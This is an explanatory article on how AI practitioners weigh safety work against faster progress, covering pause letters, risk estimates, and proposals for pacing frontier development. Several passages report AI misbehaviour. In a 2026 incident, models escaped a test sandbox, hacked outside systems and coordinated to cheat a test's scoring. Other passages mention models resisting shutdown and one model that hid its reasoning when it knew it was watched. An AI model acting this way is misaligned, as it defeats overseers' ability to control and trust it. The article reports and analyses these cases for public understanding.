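# What AI practitioners think about safety, and how it bears on the choice between safety work and faster progress

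## Who the practitioners are and what they disagree about

AI practitioners are the people who research or build AI systems in universities, companies and public bodies. They disagree about how dangerous those systems are, and about whether the companies that train the most capable ones should slow down until they can make their systems safer. Their opinions are unusually influential because practitioners choose what to research and run the tests before a release, and a few of them decide how an institution divides its money between safety and faster progress.

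Most of the argument is about the frontier companies, those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The people and their incentives

University researchers build their careers on publications and grants and have no product to ship, but they mostly have to study the safety of leading models from outside the companies that build them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of the field, reports that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as training code and dataset size for several of the most resource-intensive ones.

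Researchers and engineers at the frontier companies have the access that academics lack. They also have release dates to meet, and those who own shares gain when the models sell. Much of their work is making models more capable. Their colleagues on the safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them in use and study how to make them behave as intended.

A safety team that does its job well will sometimes delay a launch. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced part of a New York Times report that shows how such a conflict can go. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with the worry that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. (Marcus is a long-standing critic of the company, but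 the newspaper had seen the messages.)

Executives answer to investors as well as to staff. According to a New York Times report that The Irish Times carried in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year, both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to slow down, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Many of the same executives think the technology is dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

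Ethics researchers study what AI systems already do to people, and they mostly work separately from safety researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and 609 covered both. Among people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

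Safety research goes back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their writing on machines far more intelligent than people, while ethics research draws on critical theory and the social study of science. Ethics researchers object that worry about unlikely future catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Those on the engineering side reply that a call for "justice" is hard to turn into a change to a model. The 83.1% figure probably overstates how separate the camps are. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of authors with two or more papers had keywords from both sides in their work.

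### What the terms mean

Capability work is research and engineering meant mainly to make AI systems able to do more, such as training a programming model to repair a whole application when it could previously repair only one function. Safety work is meant mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems more than better capabilities would by themselves. For example, a team might test whether the same model will help someone write a computer virus, and train it to refuse.

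In this debate, AI ethics means work on harms such as bias, surveillance, exploitation and concentrated power, mostly in systems already in use. An ethics researcher might check whether an employer's CV-screening software marks down applicants with foreign names, and then ask how a rejected applicant can appeal.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. If a manager tells a programming assistant to make all the tests pass and the assistant deletes the tests that fail, that is a small failure of alignment. Alignment differs from control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, but people might also keep control of an unaligned system if the safety measures around it are good enough. Researchers dispute whether any measures can be good enough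 for a highly capable system.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Nobody could correct such a catastrophe afterward, the way a car maker can recall cars with faulty brakes. "Loss of control" has more than one official definition, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models uses the term for the risks that arise when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, which requires that nobody controls the system any longer and nobody can see a clear way to regain control. A lapse that people repair within a week could meet the European definition but not the stricter one.

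Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. For example, a single system might do a household's taxes and teach the children algebra, each as well as the person now paid to do it. The definition is loose, however. When the radio programme Science Friday asked the journalist Will Heaven what AGI means, he first said "I have no idea", then settled on a system that handles a wide range of cognitive tasks as well as a human can. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) sets the bar at the level of the best humans on almost any task. Two practitioners who give different dates for AGI may therefore be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about the pace of progress.

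### Work that counts as both

Some projects are safety work and capability work at once. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters like. Researchers who worried about alignment did much of the early work on this method, as a first step towards systems that do what people want. The method also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for.

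In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with capability tests. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, extracted from twelve standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, and checked how closely it tracked the models' results on tests that researchers use for safety. The score closely tracked two popular measures of alignment with human preferences. Its correlation was 78.7% with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so on these numbers the two alignment tests look much like capability tests. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher alignment score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

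The finding concerns tests more than training techniques. Votes for the nicer answer are a limited measure of alignment, and a training method can make a model both safer and more useful. The models are also old by now. But anyone who adds up what a company spends on safety still has to decide how to classify work like this, and a critic of the company will probably classify it differently than the company does.

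### How safety became a public subject

For a long time the field mostly regarded warnings about powerful AI as science fiction from outsiders. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a group of leading researchers whom the president of the field's main American scientific society convened in 2008. The panellists were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on any large scale. In later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the prevailing view that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. By his account, about five years after the panel a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

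The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was founded in 2014. Two years later, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

The argument reached the general public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would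 audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting, among others, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two of the best-known academics in the field. Both signed it. DW reported that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and some researchers at DeepMind also signed. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names a week after the letter's date, and two days later the institute reported over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The count eventually reached 31,810. These totals are an imperfect measure of support, because people had added false names before the institute tightened its checks, and the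 institute conceded that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a law or any other specific measure. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and to see how many colleagues shared them.

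Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three frontier companies also signed, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and that the organisers had verified each signatory by email or personal contact. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign without changing anything their companies were doing, so their signatures are very weak evidence of what they would give up for their beliefs, though decent evidence of what they believed, or were willing to be seen believing.

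### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get a better result on the test. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI knew for several days. Booth, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. In August, OpenAI published a technical report showing that staff had seen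 warning signs weeks before the breach and failed to act on them, and that the models had got into other outside systems too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then Anthropic and Meta had said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and OpenAI had paused some of its model work.

The incident changed the discussion mainly because it was a real case. Until then, sceptics could fairly answer most talk of AI systems escaping human control by asking for a single example outside a laboratory. The New York Times found that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many of them agreed the industry was building AI too fast. Within days, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development, and in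 September an Anthropic researcher's public resignation set off a second wave. According to the blog post *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, Amodei wrote in an essay that same week that the breach was one of two developments that had convinced him the industry needed to slow down.

Practitioners still disagreed after OpenAI disclosed the cyber attack. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Khlaaf's view was that the models were carrying out a task OpenAI had given them, with access it had also given them, under a faulty reward. The security researcher Dan Guido called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that safety work has to happen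 in the open, with AI tools available to every defender. Safety advocates came to nearly the opposite conclusion about open models, because anyone can download them and some users remove their guardrails.

Khlaaf is right that the episode doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. It also falls short of the International AI Safety Report's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder. But it matches what safety researchers had been describing since *Concrete Problems*, a system that pursues a badly specified reward into places its designers never meant it to go. Much of the disagreement is about what to call the episode, and the rest is about how much worse the next one could be.

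### Four views

Practitioners who take a public position mostly hold one of four views, though some combine them. Some want to slow capability work until safety catches up. Others think safety-minded developers should stay at the frontier and make AI safer from there. A third group would put present harms first, and a fourth considers the danger overstated. NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* includes critics who doubt that current training methods can reach even human-level intelligence. Disputes about facts underlie the four views: how many practitioners hold each one, why so many others stay out of the discussion or keep quiet, whether safety work slows progress, and whether a company's staff can change what it does.

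## The case for slowing capability work until safety catches up

Practitioners who want AI development to slow down mostly argue that companies are learning to make AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to understand and control them. The gap could widen quickly if AI systems start doing the research that produces their successors. And if people permanently lose control of a very capable system, they can't try again. These practitioners conclude that capability work should go no faster than safety work allows. Someone could accept their premises and still think that a careful developer should keep going.

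### The argument step by step

Some of the best evidence that safety work is behind comes from the people who do it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Anna Wang, an Anthropic employee who used to work at Google DeepMind, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts.

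The Hugging Face break-in showed a similar gap in systems that already exist. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. OpenAI could build agents that coordinate on this scale before it could reliably notice them doing so. Still, Hubinger thinks "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams reported, and the argument for slowing down is mostly about systems that companies have yet to build.

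In automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. If machines can do a year of research in a month, people may not be able to check the results that fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to the notes to Shapira's *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, thinks that nobody knows how fast it would go, and that it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

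AI systems could speed up safety research too, so automation widens the gap only if capability work is easier to automate. It probably is, because tests can measure a model's capability, while nobody has an equally good measure of whether it can be trusted. But this is a conjecture. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compared the argument with the record of 2023 to 2025 and found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no misalignment that was both lethal and intractable. The Hugging Face incident happened after that period. It is evidence about how far AI agents will go on their own, but it doesn't show a system improving itself without limit.

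This risk differs from most engineering risks because the harm would be irreversible. Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that people would have no second chance if AI took over, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report of the interview. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who used to worry about AI doom, expects smaller failures to come first. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he argued that bad things can happen short of extinction "and then we get an opportunity to stop things". The host, Liron Shapira, answered that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a button to press.

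The Hugging Face break-in gives each of them some support. People did react to it as a warning, but OpenAI was slow to notice it, and Korman's view depends on people noticing in time.

The last step in the argument, from danger to delay, is that a delay postpones new medicines and profits, while extinction is permanent. The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. This is a good argument for spending more on safety but a weaker one for a halt, which helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer and if less careful developers don't take the lead.

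### Who holds it, and how strongly

Hubinger's figure is the most widely repeated. The post put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) replaced that timeframe with an earlier deadline of 2030.

Hinton is more tentative than the headlines suggest. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that a BBC interviewer asked him whether the chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, was above 10%. He answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%, but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In the October interview he gave 10% to 20% over the coming decades. His estimate of when the danger will arrive has changed more than the percentage. According to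 Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he used to expect it in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps 10 or less.

Yoshua Bengio signed both of the 2023 letters, and so is on record in favour of a pause as well as a general warning.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. As reported, neither estimate includes a date, so they aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

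Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years, mainly because the leading companies are concentrating power in their own hands. That is a different concern, but it can also lead people to call for slower capability work.

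### The frominside.ai testimonies

Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research published on the site frominside.ai in September 2026. Palisade studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, and it became known in 2025 for tests in which some models tried to avoid being shut down. Its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, was a security engineer at Anthropic until 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a couple of years after starting Palisade, Ladish decided that there was plenty of research on AI escaping human control and that the field now needed people to explain it to the public. The videos are part of that effort.

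Palisade filmed 22 interviews and had published 12 by the time of SMARTmania's report, all with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Ladish was the only one from Anthropic. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power, that probably nobody would control it, and that it must not be allowed to happen.

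The participants also said that AI labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If so, urging caution can be a poor career move even when nobody tries to silence the employee. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that before she left in 2024, the organisation was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to influence where the technology was going.

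Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative. It recruited through its own contacts, mostly people with something to say agreed to take part, and safety staff are over-represented. Safety staff are also the people most likely to feel undervalued next to the colleagues who train the models. The videos are therefore good evidence that some well-placed insiders are sincerely afraid, but they are almost no help in estimating how many. The interviewees also propose no shared remedy, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* points out.

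### From more safety staff to a ban

"Slowing down" covers demands that have little in common beyond the worry behind them.

The mildest demand is for more safety staff, more computing power for their experiments and stronger internal rules, all of which a company could provide without changing its training schedule. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September, is close to this position. It wants "stronger safeguards" and a way for workers to hold a company to its safety commitments.

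A company can also release models more slowly. OpenAI said in late September that it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it had just launched. Holding a model back limits what outsiders can do with it, but the company can still use it internally, including for AI research. A slower release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. Irving, who is unimpressed, told Reuters, "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'", and said that someone doing a very dangerous thing should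 just slow down.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, some AI workers urged their top executives to stop developing the technology until it had proper safeguards. PauseAI US, a campaign group, wants an international treaty that pauses frontier development until it is safe to proceed. Deciding when these conditions have been met would be difficult. If nobody can say what adequate safety for a superintelligence would look like, a conditional pause is hard to tell apart from an indefinite one.

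Still stricter proposals call for a halt to training, as the 2023 pause letter did, or for a ban. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules, and ban superintelligence outright. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, has co-written "AI 2040", a roadmap for delaying superintelligence. Under this plan, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China become so transparent about their AI research that neither needs to race.

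People at different points on this range can be harsher about each other than about their opponents. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, and said "You don’t get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic" in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. In a later episode, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she criticized Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, partly because he had once planned to build a superintelligence without the public's consent. Hubinger, whose estimate is among the most alarming from anyone still at a frontier company, believes that Anthropic "is trying its best". A count of people who "support slowing down" would group Elmore, Hubinger and Amodei together.

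### Where the probabilities come from

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction come mostly from judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on them in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate much of the risk from asteroids because asteroids obey known physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor think look more rigorous than they are. They object to governments imposing burdensome restrictions based on a number that nobody can explain to the people affected, though they don't object to forecasting in general.

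The spread of the estimates supports them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, according to the Irish Times. Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times higher, for a much shorter period. The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes this disagreement as a sign that "we are clueless", though she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If we are clueless, the low estimates have no better basis than the high ones.

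Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton more or less agreed, replying that he meant only to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. His reply is a fair defence of the number as a warning, but it concedes that the number is not a measurement. Whether this matters depends on the remedy. Hiring more safety researchers makes sense whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Stopping the training of new models everywhere would mean giving up far more, so a government considering it has good reason to ask which figure is closer to the truth.

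### What would count against it

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) notes that the usual way to test a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, is little use when the forecast is human extinction. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook project tries to get around this by having AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths, because people will be able to see whether those happen. Its forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

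Each step in the argument is easier to test than the overall probability. The case for slowing would weaken if automated research stalled for lack of computing power, if an alignment method kept working as models became much more capable, or if companies reliably caught their own agents' misbehavior early. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that control without alignment is enough. Evidence on either claim would advance the debate more than further probability estimates.

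Critics also ask how AI would lead to catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that we should examine the actual pathways, and that the new risks will probably look much like the old ones. When the BBC asked Hinton how AI could cause a catastrophe, he mentioned cyberattacks, engineered viruses and manipulating people by talking to them, and added that there were countless other ways. Each of the three he named could do great harm, but would need several more steps to kill everyone. Hinton argues that we have never dealt with anything smarter than ourselves and shouldn't expect to foresee its methods. He may well be right, but this also makes his claim hard to refute.

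### Why some of them stay

Despite these views, Nanda works at Google DeepMind. He says he would leave if he didn't think his work was directly reducing the risk, and that his leaving wouldn't stop the companies from building these systems. Others concluded that they should leave. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, and Alex Turner, whose job at DeepMind was to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026.

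Readers may naturally suspect that money influences what lab employees say about risk, or that their talk of doom is advertising for a powerful product. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade videos that they should absolutely distrust her, because the lab pays her. Phuong's answer is better, since readers can't check Thomas's offer. Nanda's test has the same problem, because the person who decides whether the work reduces the risk would have to give up the job if it didn't.

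Nanda's reasoning also applies only to a single employee leaving. If a whole company stopped, the race would lose a leading competitor, and Irving thinks companies could stop on their own. He accuses them of "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem". Companies usually reply that stopping alone would make things worse, because it would leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

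## The case for staying at the frontier while making AI safer

Most leaders of frontier AI companies, and many of their staff, accept that AI could be catastrophic but still want to build it, partly because they fear leaving it to careless rivals. They also argue that safety researchers need the strongest models to study, that a careful company at the front can raise everyone's standards, and that if one company stops alone, a rival will take its place. Any of these premises could be true while the others are false, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a lot.

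### How Anthropic and OpenAI put it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding. In his view, the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A careful company could therefore lower the total risk by joining the field, because other companies would copy its published safety techniques and match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

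OpenAI's version of the case centres on gradual deployment. In the same 2023 blog post that warned of "grievous harm", Altman argued that society copes better with a series of steadily stronger systems than with one sudden leap, because people can find each model's faults while the stakes are still fairly low and governments have time to write rules. He also thought an early start might be safer than a late one, since more computing power would be available later to make a sudden jump possible.

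Gradual deployment depends on a company's willingness to wait when tests go badly. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI found its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

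### Access to the strongest models

Amodei makes the access argument most clearly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can study how they do them. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument. Investigators learned a good deal from it about how a large group of agents can organise itself to cheat, which they couldn't have learned from GPT-4.

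This shows that somebody has to study strong models, but not that the people who study them have to build them. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents without training any frontier models of their own. Outsiders currently see less than staff do. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the companies that promised evaluators employee-level access have withheld some of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. But the companies could choose to give evaluators more access.

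A company could also use this argument to justify training new models indefinitely, since each one will be more useful to study than the last. Amodei now draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the risk.

### Influence over rivals

Amodei's evidence for the Race to the Top comes mainly from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A better-documented case came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and Altman replied that "we will do the same".

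Hosting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead, so the example is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a precaution that required a large one. Less cautious companies can also influence others to relax their safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025, stating that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

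Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this "top" is still far too low. Nobody has measured whether the influence outweighs the acceleration, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since we can't observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

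### Replacement by rivals

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, because its staff would go elsewhere and its cloud providers would find other customers. He thinks progress might even speed up, since the leading project would end up with more of the talent and chips. If the most safety-conscious company were the one to leave, it would also lose its ability to lobby for anything better.

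The 10% is a guess, and it may be too low for the two leading companies. People who joined a company because of its caution may also be the least likely to move to a less cautious one, but the mechanism is still plausible.

Geoffrey Irving, who thinks companies overplay the coordination problem, had been arguing with an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon. Scott Alexander agrees with Irving that there are good, specific plans for a global slowdown, but like Roon, he doubts that one company can achieve much by stopping. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi sides with Irving on the ethics, holding that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone has to provide a very good reason to continue. Alexander worries that if a global pause never comes, the world will depend on careful companies, and a campaign to make those companies quit will have removed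 them.

China is the usual example of the less careful rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines whether China would carry on at the same speed and overtake. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, going by public release dates. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy datasets and training environments once these get cheaper. An estimate based on the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in computing power puts them about 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the computing power or methods of American companies would significantly reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

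These estimates depend on scarce evidence about distillation, but they do weaken the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead. They offer Anthropic no reassurance about stopping alone, since OpenAI is not seven months behind.

### From racing carefully to pacing

The leaders' position changed during 2026. In January Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read it as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. By the summer Amodei wanted governments to be able to intervene when a company deployed a dangerous system. In July the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the staff letter on pacing, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

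*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. In it, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which he saw a swarm of agents that would have been catastrophic if it had been more capable and no better aligned. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

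Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. One is for each frontier company to give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Amodei borrowed this idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Another step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer went further. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits could also apply to computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI in AI research. The remaining step is for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.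 Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting, and he committed Anthropic only to the outside evaluators.

Musk, whose company SpaceX also trains frontier models, replied "Dario is right". Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Hassabis thought the essay pointed towards the right path, with details still to work out, and connected it to Google DeepMind's own call for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

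They did not all agree to the same thing. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities would slow releases but not development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the call, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

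### A common limit based on perplexity

To agree on a limit, companies need something to measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring perplexity.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To score the model, researchers check what probability it gave to each token that actually came next in text it never saw in training. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

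Pachocki published scores for how well OpenAI's models predict the company's internal code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These differences are small, with perplexity falling from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in the basic training of models as soon as 2027, and that alignment research probably won't advance fast enough to allow progress to accelerate fully.

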